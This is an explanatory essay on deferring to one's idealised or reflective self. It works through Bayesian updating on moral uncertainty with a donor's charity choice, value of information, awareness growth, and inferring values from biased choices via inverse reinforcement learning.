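Schwarz doubts that this counts against evidential decision theory, because the same pattern appears in a choice that is plainly rational. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning through an administrative error. She buys one, later forgets whether she did, and then hears whether she won. If she won, she hopes she didn't pay, since $1,000 is better than $999. If she lost, she hopes she at least kept her dollar. So she could be certain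 in advance that she would hope not to have bought a ticket. If she was confident that she would buy one, she expected to value not having bought it at about $500 later, whereas at the time she valued not buying at close to nothing.

Mary violates Arntzenius's principle without making any mistake, but she satisfies the one Schwarz derived. If she doesn't buy a ticket and later values not having bought one at $1,000, the error has made her a winner, so that outcome is worth $1,000 to her now. The two principles give different results because the probability of her later news depends on her choice. She expects to hear of a win mainly because she expects to buy a ticket.

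A causal decision theorist can reply that Mary's later hope is about what would be good news. If she wins, she would almost certainly have won nothing had she not bought a ticket, so she has no reason to regret buying one. This reply seems right, and it suggests that Arntzenius's principle is safer for judgments about what to choose than for hopes about what one has chosen. In a later post, Schwarz discusses a related principle about preferences and says that evidential decision theorists need to explain what is wrong with it.

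Someone who defers to an idealised self therefore has to be careful about what she asks. A better-informed self that is told only that Mary won might hope she had kept her dollar, but Mary needs its advice about whether to buy a ticket.

### Pettigrew on one true utility function

Schwarz's derivation does not revise a person's basic values, but on some views she can learn about those too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers the view, which he attributes in roughly this form to Ralph Wedgwood, that a single utility function is objectively correct. On this view, a person's own utilities are her best estimates of the correct ones. She reaches them by averaging over the candidate functions, as the donor averages over her possible idealised selves. If her values change, she has changed her mind about what is valuable, and the opinions of her past and future selves are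 evidence on that question.

Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is twenty and thinking of joining the army. She is unsure which of two utility functions is correct and thinks them equally likely. Both give civilian life a utility of 5, but one gives a soldier's life 9 and the other gives it 1, so enlisting is also worth 5 to her. By thirty she will be 90% confident of one function or the other, and will value soldiering at 8.2 or 1.8. She considers these equally likely, so her expected later valuation is 5, the same as her present one, and she doesn't have to choose between them. Pettigrew proves that this holds for anyone who satisfies Reflection and who thinks that, whatever she does, the state of the world is independent of which utility function is correct.

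Other cases are less clear. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities when he retires. If he accepts, he cannot withdraw later. He likes the idea now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Someone who believes in one true utility function can say that Fernando's opinion about value will change for no good reason, so he may ignore his later opinion, just as the woman eating spaghetti may ignore what she will later believe about her dinner.

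Fernando's partner Franklin prefers health charities to educational ones but expects to reverse that preference when he retires. He thinks both preferences are reasonable, and so is the way he will move from one to the other. Pettigrew denies that Franklin must therefore adopt the later preference now. He compares Franklin to someone whose evidence permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 that the stock market will crash. Over two hours, her credence moves from 0.45 to 0.46, though she learns nothing new. Neither credence is a mistake, and she need not adopt the second early just because she expects to hold it later.

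Pettigrew thinks Franklin should treat his later opinion as evidence and ask how well it indicates the truth. An example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec shows how the answer can vary. Ten people assess the same hypotheses from the same evidence. On each hypothesis, nine are right and one is wrong, but nobody can predict who will be wrong. A woman in the group who judges a hypothesis to be true is therefore 90% confident of it. She then asks another member at random. If he is 10% confident, her confidence should fall to 50%, because disagreement is nine times as likely if she is the one who is wrong. If he is 90% confident, she should become certain, because two people are never wrong about the same hypothesis. Pettigrew imagines replacing the other nine people with her future selves. Depending on what she knows about them, she might compromise with a future self, adopt its opinion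 entirely, or become more confident than either of them was.

Pettigrew objects to the claim that there is one true utility function. He accepts that some things are objectively better than others, as a scratched finger is better than the destruction of the world. But he finds it extremely implausible that there are facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, or whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by how much. Without such facts, there is no single function to estimate.

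Without such a function, he thinks, values differ importantly from beliefs. Suppose a group of people share the same utilities but have different credences. If one of them updates her credences in light of everyone else's and then uses them to decide for the group, the others cannot call her unfair, because they all wanted her to get at the truth. If their utilities differ and she decides by her own, the others can complain that she has ignored what matters to them. Pettigrew thinks a person's past and future selves could make the same complaint, so he proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and possible future selves.

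An idealising subjectivist could try to avoid both the objection and the averaging by replacing the objective utility function with that of her own idealised self. She then doesn't need facts about whether physics is better than music for everyone, but she still needs facts about how much better one of them is for her, and there may be none if her values are underdetermined. Her younger and older selves may also have different idealised selves. If reflection would lead the young Fernando to favour charity and the old Fernando to favour his children, they are estimating different things, and the old Fernando can still complain that a binding decision ignored him.

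### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Suppose, however, that a person does have a single idealised self, and that by "good" she means "what my idealised self would want". It seems that the more confident she is that something is good, the more she should want it. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis argued that no rational agent could satisfy an exact version of this requirement. He was attacking a view about motivation, but according to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), his argument would count equally against subjectivists who take "good" to mean "satisfying my considered desires".

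The thesis Lewis attacked is called *desire as belief*. If Å is the proposition that A is good, then

V(A) = P(Å)

Here V(A) is how desirable the person finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis also assumed *Invariance*, which means that learning A is true does not change how desirable she finds it.

Brandt's professor illustrates the conflict. Let A be that he moves to Los Angeles, and Å that his idealised self would want him to. He starts out 50% confident of each and thinks they are independent. His desire to move is therefore 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if he learned that he was moving. Now suppose he learns only that at least one of the two is true. This rules out one of four equally likely combinations, and Å is true in two of the remaining three, so his credence in Å rises to 2/3, and so does his desire to move. But given that he moves, Å is still 50% likely. If he now learned that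 he was moving, desire as belief would require his desire to fall to 0.5, while Invariance would require it to stay at 2/3. Lewis concluded that desire as belief was inconsistent with Bayesian decision theory.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects Invariance instead. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of A is usually taken to measure how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day will not be very excited to learn that she will. As she becomes certain of A, its desirability approaches that of a tautology, which is never news. So Invariance is false in the theory Lewis used.

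Lewis defended it by considering possibilities so specific that they include a complete account of what is good. He argued that beliefs about goodness could not affect how desirable anyone found such a possibility, because the possibility already specifies what is good. The paper replies that this argument requires possibilities that specify their own goodness, and that people can believe in ordinary facts about goodness without accepting such possibilities.

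Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had earlier pointed out a possible escape from the argument. What makes something good may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind, so the content of "A is good" can change when she learns something. Others had hoped to save desire as belief by moving to causal decision theory. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that this does not easily save it, since Lewis's argument can be restated for some versions of that theory, and the version that blocks it has other problems.

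Even without Invariance, desire as belief fails in its simple form, which equates how desirable someone finds a thing with their credence that it is good. Suppose Ann and Bob fall overboard and may drown. Their friend is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about saving Bob. She finds saving both about twice as desirable as saving either one. Her credence that saving both would be good would then have to be almost 2, which is impossible. The simple thesis fails because her credence measures how sure she is that something is good, not how good she thinks it is.

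John Broome's thesis of *desire as expectation* allows for degrees of goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × P(Gᵢ | A)

In words, she should desire A to the degree of goodness she expects if A is true. This handles the case of Ann and Bob, and it follows from Jeffrey's theory if there are propositions like Gᵢ. But it seems to bring Invariance back, because learning A doesn't change any probability that is already conditional on A. The paper's solution, which is similar to Hájek and Pettit's loophole, is that learning A changes her desirability scale, so different worlds now count as good to degree i.

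This is compatible with the idealised self's wants staying the same while the actual person learns. Suppose the professor expects his idealised self to give his life a utility of 10 if he moves and 6 if he stays. He thinks the two equally likely, so he expects a utility of 8, and news that he is moving would raise that by 2. Once he is sure he is moving, he expects 10, and hearing the news again adds nothing. His expectation has changed, but the utilities of moving and staying have not. The paper makes a similar point about objective goodness, where the ranking of worlds can stay fixed while the desirability numbers change.

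So it can be consistent for a person's desires to match what she expects her idealised self to want, but the result gives her no reason to make them match. In the paper's final version of the thesis, the degrees of goodness come from the person's own desirability function, so the thesis is true even of someone who has never thought about an idealised self. Deference requires the degrees to come from the idealised self's utility function, but Jeffrey's theory does not require that.

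### Ideal Reflection

Under a recent principle, people defer directly to an ideal reasoner. In *Whose expected value?*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jesse Clifton noted that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, often talk about "the" expected value of a project. This is puzzling if expected values depend on each person's credences. Clifton suggests understanding it as the expected value that an ideal agent would assign with our evidence but vastly greater powers of reasoning.

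Clifton then proposes *Ideal Reflection*, a principle for comparing two unknown quantities X and Y, such as total welfare under two programmes. Under this principle, a person should expect X to be greater than Y if and only if she expects the ideal agent's estimate of X to be greater than its estimate of Y. The principle is comparative because people can often say which of two programmes they expect to do more good without being able to put a number on either. For example, a funder may strongly favour a programme until she realises that an ideal agent would have noticed many considerations she has missed. If she then has no idea what that agent would conclude, she should be just as unsure about the programme.

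Clifton holds the evidence fixed and improves only the reasoning, whereas a later self in van Fraassen's principle may have learned more. Briggs's proof therefore does not apply, because the ideal agent does not reach its credences by conditionalising ours on new evidence. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Awareness Reflection* (2021) describes an intermediate case, in which a person defers to a version of herself who has thought of more possibilities. Someone who has never thought of a possibility has no credence in it to update. Clifton goes further and asks why we should not defer to the best version of ourselves if we defer to a better one.

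One reason not to defer to an idealised self is that there may be no best one. An ideal agent needs principles for choosing its priors, for example, and Clifton cites Carlsmith's doubts that any one process of reflection is the right way to settle such questions. If several ideal agents are equally good, a person's own expectations may have to become less definite. Clifton thinks people who consistently asked what an ideal agent would believe might become much more uncertain about the overall effects of their actions, and perhaps clueless about them.

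Ideal Reflection concerns a person's expectations, not her basic values. In Clifton's example, the ideal agent estimates total welfare better than we do, but someone has already decided that total welfare is the quantity to estimate. One commenter on the post makes the related point that a person cannot learn what she values from the principle alone.

To extend it to values, we would have to replace the ideal agent's estimates of a given quantity with the idealised self's utility function, which might count different things as good. A person would then prefer one option to another if and only if she expected her idealised self to assign it more utility. She would need a common scale for the utility functions her idealised self might have, and she would have to decide whether that self has only her present evidence, as in Clifton's principle, or all the relevant facts, as in full-information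 accounts.

Above all, a person would need a reason to treat her idealised self's values as better than her own. She has a reason to defer to its beliefs, because a better reasoner with the same evidence is more likely to be right about, for example, how many chickens a campaign will spare. A moral realist can give a similar reason for deferring to its values if she thinks reflection tends to discover the moral facts. An idealising subjectivist can defer because she thinks that what her idealised self wants determines what is valuable for her. Someone who accepts neither view might still defer because she already wants to live by the values she would have on reflection.

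## Priors and updating

To defer to an idealised self, a person needs some expectation of what that self wants. The donor's credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in strong, some and no weight for animals are her prior, but we have not yet explained where she got them. Theory gives little guidance on choosing a prior. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, asks whether any constraints on priors are particular to morality, and leaves the question open. In practice, the donor can draw on her present convictions, her record of changing her mind, the experience of similar people who have thought about animals for longer, and a preference for simple values.

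### Sources of a prior

The donor gives animals some weight now, which is a reason to expect that her idealised self would too, because that self would start with her convictions and need a reason to drop them. Present convictions are most informative about people who guard them. Gloor notes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that such people know in advance roughly where their reflection will lead. Someone who would reject any argument that cruelty is harmless can confidently predict her conclusion about cruelty. The donor is more open-minded, so her present view is weaker evidence of what she would conclude. Her view may also depend heavily on when and where she grew up. As Gloor says, intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, and they presumably felt as sure of themselves as she does.

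The donor can use her record of changing her mind to judge how far to trust her present view. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people who have already studied ethics should ask how many months they spent on it, how often they changed their view, and how much difference this made to the value of their decisions. If the donor has revised her opinion of animals three times in five years, a credence of 0.95 in any one answer is probably too high. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may be evidence of overconfidence rather than of learning. MacAskill and colleagues agree that people probably often make too much of a new moral argument, but reply that overconfidence, self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo can also stop people from changing their minds when they should. The donor's record can therefore mislead her in either direction, and it is a better guide to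 how far her views will move than to where they will end up.

To predict which way reflection would move her view, she could look at people like her who have reflected at length. According to MacAskill and colleagues, philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. If reflection caused the difference, she has some reason to expect her own reflection to have the same effect. But people who choose to study philosophy may have differed from her before they began, and those who study animal ethics may already have cared about animals.

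It is also hard to tell whose reflection went well. Vallinder points out that moral advisers, unlike meteorologists, have little or no track record to check. Past philosophers are a partial exception. Jeremy Bentham defended animal rights, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts when prevailing opinion was against him, and many people now think he was right. Immanuel Kant held that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects. This difference might count in favour of Bentham's utilitarianism, or it might show only that he was temperamentally more detached than Kant. Vallinder would want to examine both men's complete works before drawing a conclusion. Even if nine in ten careful thinkers came to give animals strong weight, the donor, if she is an idealising subjectivist, would still have to ask whether she resembles that majority.

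Christiano's formalisation favoured simplicity by giving more credence to shorter programs, and there is an arithmetical argument for doing something similar with values. There are infinitely many possible sets of values, most of them very complicated, and the credences in them cannot add up to more than 1. So beyond some point, more complicated values must on the whole receive less and less credence. A preference for simplicity also helps to exclude bizarre principles, such as Vallinder's example of a rule that forbids murder except when the day of the month is divisible by five. That rule would perfectly fit the judgments of someone who had only ever considered murders on days not divisible by five.

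However, the arithmetic doesn't determine how complicated values can be before they start to lose credence, and a subjectivist can't use the scientist's defence of simplicity. Christiano's prior applied to programs that describe how a person thinks, and a short program could still produce very complicated values. A strong preference for simple values would also lead the donor to dismiss many of her own judgments as noise. Vallinder's account suggests that this is more reasonable for first impressions, which may reflect biases, than for judgments that survive repeated revision.

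These sources overlap. If the donor took her convictions from philosophers she has read, their agreement with her is not independent evidence. She might get her numbers by starting with the weight she now gives animals and moving half her credence to the alternatives, because her views have changed before. Among these, she might favour giving animals strong weight over giving them none, because friends who looked into farming moved that way.

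### The donor's visit to the farms

The donor spends a month working on chicken and pig farms, and her concern for animals grows. Before leaving, she had put the probability that it would grow at 0.6 if her idealised self would give animals strong weight, 0.3 if it would give them some, and 0.1 if it would give them none. Multiplying these by her priors gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.02, and dividing each by their total, 0.35, gives posteriors of about 0.51, 0.43 and 0.06. The table also shows a sceptical friend who starts with different priors, does the same work and reacts in the same way.

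| Weight given to animals | Likelihood | Donor before | Donor after | Sceptic before | Sceptic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Some | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Value of A | | 5.5 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Value of B | | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

The month multiplied the odds of strong weight against no weight by six for both the donor and the sceptic. The donor's odds rose from 1.5 to 9, and the animal charity, which was barely ahead for them, now leads comfortably. The sceptic's odds rose from about 0.07 to 0.43, but the sceptic should still give to the human charity.

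A feeling is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Vallinder makes this point about guilt. Someone who thinks guilt tends to follow wrongdoing should become more confident that she did wrong when she feels guilty, but someone who thinks guilt merely keeps people obedient should not. A person who knew beforehand that she would feel guilty learns nothing new from the feeling. Similarly, if everyone who works on a farm comes home more concerned about animals, the donor's own concern is not evidence about her in particular.

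### What it is worth to investigate first

Had her concern not grown, the donor would have used the complementary likelihoods of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Her posteriors would have been about 0.18, 0.54 and 0.28, and B would have led by 5.6 to 4.5. So before she left, she had a 0.35 chance of coming home to an option worth 7.29 and a 0.65 chance of coming home to one worth 5.63. The expected value of going first and then choosing was

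0.35 × 7.29 + 0.65 × 5.63 = 6.21

Choosing at once would have been worth 5.5, so the month was worth 0.71 to her. If a gift's value is proportional to its size, she should have been willing to spend up to about 11% of the money on the trip. If she had known her idealised self's view for certain, she could have chosen A if that view gave animals strong weight and B otherwise, for an expected value of 7.2. That gain of 1.7 is the most that any investigation of this one question could be worth to her.

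The month did not help the sceptic make this choice, because she would have given to B whatever happened. MacAskill and colleagues show how sharply the value of an investigation can fall to zero. The head of a foundation has $10 million to give. She can buy malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or fund campaigns that would get 380 million hens out of cages. She is 99% confident that freeing a hen has no value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. If it is worth that much, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million such years. On her current credences she should buy the nets, but she should be willing to pay $3.7 million first to learn the truth about hens.

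She cannot buy certainty, but she could find out which side the philosophical arguments favour on balance. If she thinks the favoured side is right 90% of the time, finding out is worth $2.3 million to her. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would buy nets even if the arguments favoured the hens. These figures assume that she knows how reliable philosophical argument is. For a subjectivist, the relevant reliability is how well the arguments predict where her own reflection would lead, which is even harder to measure.

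In another of their examples, Sophie is choosing between aid work and a legal career that would support her family. She is 95% sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they matter equally. She should be willing to give up at most a little over 16 of her 40 working years to find out which is right, though a few years of study might teach her most of what she needs. Gloor describes the same trade-off for reflection in general, which is worth the time if greater clarity about one's values outweighs what is lost by delaying.

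In a 1967 paper, I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, since she can ignore it and choose as she would have anyway. This supports gathering evidence before choosing. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) explains that the theorem can fail if the agent's choice affects which hypothesis is true, if other people react badly to her learning something, or if her credences are imprecise. The theorem may therefore not apply to a donor who keeps a separate set of credences for each acceptable procedure.

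### Changes of mind she can foresee

The donor's expected posterior equals her prior, just as the cyclist's did. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that this follows from the law of total probability. Before the trip, she had a 35% chance of coming home with a credence of 0.51 in strong weight and a 65% chance of one of 0.18. She could therefore predict that her credence would probably fall, but only because the fall would be smaller than the less likely rise.

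*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* discusses a weaker requirement, from van Fraassen, that a person's present credence should lie within the range of credences she might have later. If the donor would return with a credence above 0.5 in strong weight whatever view she reached, she cannot reasonably leave with a credence of 0.3. The paper shows that the requirement holds for agents who update by conditioning, always know what time it is and forget nothing. This result does not apply to someone who expects to think for centuries and lose track of the time.

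Suppose the donor is about to take a course on animal ethics. Her credence in strong weight is 0.3, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the course will raise it to 0.8 and a 10% chance that it will leave it unchanged, so her expected later credence is 0.75. Like Briggs's agnostic, she has to judge how the course would change her mind. If it would do so only by giving her good reasons, she should move to 0.75 now. If students just copy a charismatic teacher, she can stay at 0.3, but then she should not treat her later opinion as a discovery. If she expects some of both, she might raise her credence part of the way and take the course to find out which arguments persuade her.

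Gloor thinks it reasonable to expect new insights, perhaps even moral revolutions, if people get to think under better conditions. If the donor expects to change her mind but does not know in which direction, she has a reason to be less confident in her current views and to keep her options open. This alone does not give her a reason to favour animals. If she expects a moral revolution to increase concern for animals because past changes extended concern to more and more beings, she has evidence about its direction, and her present credence should already reflect it.

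### Reasoning that an ideal Bayesian has already done

Some of the donor's uncertainty comes from reasoning she has not done. An ideal Bayesian would not have this uncertainty, because they would already know all the consequences of their beliefs. But much of reflection is finding these consequences. The donor may take a year to notice that her beliefs about pain commit her to caring about fish. She has observed nothing new in that year, so there seems to be nothing for her to conditionalise on.

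*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs as *logical uncertainty*. Every real reasoner has this uncertainty, because its beliefs have more consequences than it could store in memory. To model how a reasoner could still have sensible credences, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, treat credences as prices in a stock market. A share in a logical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who prices the share at 50 cents has a credence of 0.5. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited potential losses could make unlimited profits from it over time. *Logical Induction* (2016) explains that such reasoners can learn to assign high probabilities to sentences well before anyone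 proves them, and that they learn to trust their own future beliefs.

So a theory of rational credence need not assume logical omniscience. This approach fits Christiano's definition of U particularly well, because the output of a fixed program on a fixed input is a logical fact. But the guarantee is about profits over unlimited time, and doesn't show that the price is right on the day the donor has to choose. Nor are her moral ideas sentences in a formal language. She can still take a more modest lesson from this work and treat the results of her own thinking as observations. If she spends a week looking for a way to reconcile two of her convictions and fails, she can ask how likely this failure would be if they were compatible, and adjust her credences accordingly.

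### Concepts that no prior covered

Reflection can also make someone able to consider a possibility she had never thought of, which is called *awareness growth*. Vallinder uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a person who wakes up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can share her kidneys for nine months. Before hearing the story, most people had no credence, however vague, that such a person has a duty to stay connected, because they had never considered the possibility. The same can happen when a utilitarian first hears of a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for his organs. Vallinder thinks that if she had no view about the surgeon for her principle to contradict, it is wrong to say she had overlooked a contradiction in her beliefs.

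The donor could try to prepare for this by adding a row to her table for "something I have not thought of", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. Some object that this requires a credence in a proposition she does not understand. She might estimate a rough credence from her record of past surprises, but she still would not know how much A and B are worth if the unknown possibility is true. Without those utilities, she cannot include the row in her average.

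Under another proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø put forward in 2013, the ratios between the donor's old credences should stay the same after the new idea arrives. If she thought strong weight was three times as likely as no weight, she should still think so after adding a third possibility. Stefánsson and Steele offer a counterexample, which Vallinder reports. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. This should reduce his credence in the affair by a larger proportion than his credence that she is overworked. Likewise, it may occur to the donor that she became fond of the particular hens she fed, not of hens in general. This would weaken the case for strong weight more than the case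 for none.

Vallinder suggests that people can respond to a new moral principle in two steps. They first leave their credences in old judgments alone, then revise them after thinking about the principle. On this account, two people could start with the same credences, become aware of the same possibilities, and end up with radically different views without either being irrational. If so, awareness growth is another way a single person's reflection could have more than one reasonable outcome.

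London and Mohseni show that someone can plan for ideas she hasn't had. In their example, an arborist and a baker are about to fight over a rare orange when they stop to consider what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so dividing the orange is better for both than either had realised. Neither had a credence about that arrangement beforehand, but people can have credences about how much a closer look would change an option's value without knowing what they will notice.

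Suppose the donor values A at 5.5 and expects to discover two ways of giving to it, one worth 7 and the other worth 4. She does not yet know what will distinguish them, but she expects to be able to choose between them. If she thinks an unspecified gift is equally likely to be of either kind, its average value is still 5.5. Once she can tell them apart, however, she can choose the gift worth 7. London and Mohseni prove under broad conditions that refining one's values in this way has positive expected utility. They assume that she thinks the refined options might differ in value and that, as with ordinary evidence, she does not expect the average to rise or fall. The result covers more precise versions of her existing commitments, which they distinguish from experiences that transform her preferences.

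### Experiences that change her values

The donor's month on a farm may have changed what she cares about. In the calculation, her growing concern counted as evidence of what her idealised self wanted all along. But feeding hens every morning might make people care about hens. If so, her concern would have grown whatever her idealised self wanted before she went.

She can include this in the calculation if she knows what she is trying to predict. Suppose she is trying to predict the idealised self of the woman who left home, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that farm work simply makes visitors care more about animals. If it does, she puts the probability that her concern would grow at 0.8 on all three hypotheses. Averaging this with her original likelihoods gives 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45. Her posteriors are then about 0.37, 0.48 and 0.16. After the month, A still leads, but by 6.0 to 5.3 instead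 of 7.3 to 5.0.

This works only if the donor has a view about whether farm work belongs in the idealisation procedure. If it does, her idealised self has also done the month of farm work, and she has no reason to discount the change just because farm work softens people. If it doesn't, the change may be a distortion. The likelihood therefore depends on which procedure is right, and if nothing settles which one is, the likelihood has no definite value. Bayes' theorem can't solve this problem, because the likelihoods are inputs to it. The donor can still do the calculation for each procedure and check whether the results favour the same charity.

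### When the prior determines the answer

The donor and the sceptic had the same experience and agreed on how likely it was under each hypothesis, but they still chose different charities. If neither prior is better than the other, the Bayesian calculation may seem only to return each person's original opinion.

A second experience, as informative as the first and independent of it, would move the sceptic's posteriors to about 0.38, 0.47 and 0.15, and A would then lead for her too, by 6.2 to 5.2. But a second month on the same farms would not be independent, because whatever affected her in the first month would probably affect her again. Most evidence about her reflective preferences has the same problem, since it comes from one person with one temperament. There is even less evidence about where she would stand after a thousand years of thought.

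The donor might try to avoid an arbitrary choice by adopting every possible prior at once. Vallinder shows that someone who starts with all credences between 0 and 1, and updates each of them, will still have that whole range after any evidence short of proof, because for any such evidence some priors are extreme enough to hardly change. Vallinder therefore rejects the view that a lack of evidence requires maximally imprecise credences, but allows that some imprecision can be rational. If the donor instead adopts only her own prior and the sceptic's, her credence in strong weight ranges from 0.05 to 0.3 before the farms and from 0.17 to 0.51 afterwards. The new range is higher but also wider, and it still gives no overall ranking of A and B.

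Even so, the donor can work out how much her decision depends on the prior. Suppose she keeps her prior credence in "some weight" at 0.5 and varies how she divides the other half. Before the farms, she needed a credence above about 0.29 in strong weight to favour A, so her 0.3 was barely enough. After the farms, any prior above about 0.11 is enough. She no longer has to defend 0.3 over 0.2, because both now favour A, but a sceptic who started at 0.05 would still not choose A.

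## Inferring reflective values from imperfect choices

The donor's evidence so far has been her own reaction to a month of farm work. People also reveal what they want through ordinary choices, so a friend who has watched her shop and give for ten years knows a lot about what she wants. But choices also reflect mistakes, so if the friend infers her values directly from her behaviour, he will find her actual preferences, mistakes included. To predict her reflective preferences, he has to separate her values from her mistakes, then ask what those values would have led her to choose if she hadn't made the mistakes.

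In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. To weigh these explanations, an observer needs a model of how wants and beliefs produce choices. A common one makes better options more probable without guaranteeing that the person takes the best:

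P(a) is proportional to e^(α × EU(a))

EU(a) is the expected utility of option *a* given what the person believes, and α measures how reliably she picks the better option. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α increases, she becomes almost certain to choose the best option. If α is 1 and Ben expects 2.2 more units of utility from one can than from the other, he will take the can he expects to be better about 90% of the time.

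Suppose the observer has heard Ben complain about anchovies and is 90% confident that he prefers tuna. She also thinks that, whichever he prefers, there is a 20% chance he has mixed up the two cans in front of him.

| What Ben wants | What he thinks he is taking | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies | Anchovies | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Anchovies | Tuna | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
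| Tuna | Anchovies | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Tuna | Tuna | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

The last column is a *joint posterior*, which gives credences in combinations of wants and beliefs. The observer should be 76% confident that Ben wants tuna. If she then learns that he read the label carefully, only the first and third rows remain, and her confidence falls to 50%. She has learned only about his beliefs, but this changes her estimate of his wants.

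Biases add a third unknown. If *u* stands for a person's values, *b* for her beliefs and *k* for her biases, then

P(u, b, k | choices) is proportional to P(choices | u, b, k) × P(u, b, k)

To predict the person's reflective choice, the observer keeps the values in each combination, corrects the beliefs, removes the biases and works out what the person would then choose. She weights each result by that combination's posterior probability. This assumes that the corrections wouldn't change the person's values, which is plausible for Ben and his tuna but less so for someone who reflects for centuries.

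### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early demonstration of this kind of inference. It was motivated by cases like a woman who smokes every day but wishes she could quit. A model that treats departures from her values as random noise may predict her smoking very well but wrongly infer that she values it.

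Their model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a bias towards immediate rewards. It divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures the strength of the bias. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes she will prefer the $100.

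The task takes place on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to the closer branch. The model can explain this by treating her as *naive*, meaning that she expects to weigh the options later as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

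Alice's change of plan puts bounds on how much she values a meal at the café. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to her, and the café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. When she is four steps from the shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 10/5, or 2. The café is six steps away, so she heads for it only if a meal there is worth more than 14. One step from the shop, the doughnut's discounted value has risen to 5, and she gives in only if the meal is worth less than 20. An observer who knows the strength of her bias, and ignores noise, can conclude that the meal is worth between 14 and 20. If the observer doesn't know k, the strength of her bias and the value of the meal will be positively correlated in the posterior.

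Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw one of the two routes after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They knew the character had accurate information, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.

In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. They were not told about the earlier trips, or that the character knew which places were open. Many suggested false beliefs, for example that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model and the judges agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route. Both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

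The third experiment tested whether people infer values that differ from the most frequent choice. Fifty participants saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. A version of the model without the bias inferred that the character preferred doughnuts.

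The result is suggestive but weak. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. A share of people is also different from one observer's credence. Still, an even split would be surprising if people took the most frequent choice as the preferred one. The experiments also can't show that the model finds anyone's real values, because the characters have only the values the experimenters gave them. Evans and colleagues want better standards than human judgment for testing such models.

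### What later work has found

The general problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell originally proposed looking for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a margin. This approach suits a skilled driver better than it suits Alice, because her behaviour is not the best way to get anything she wants.

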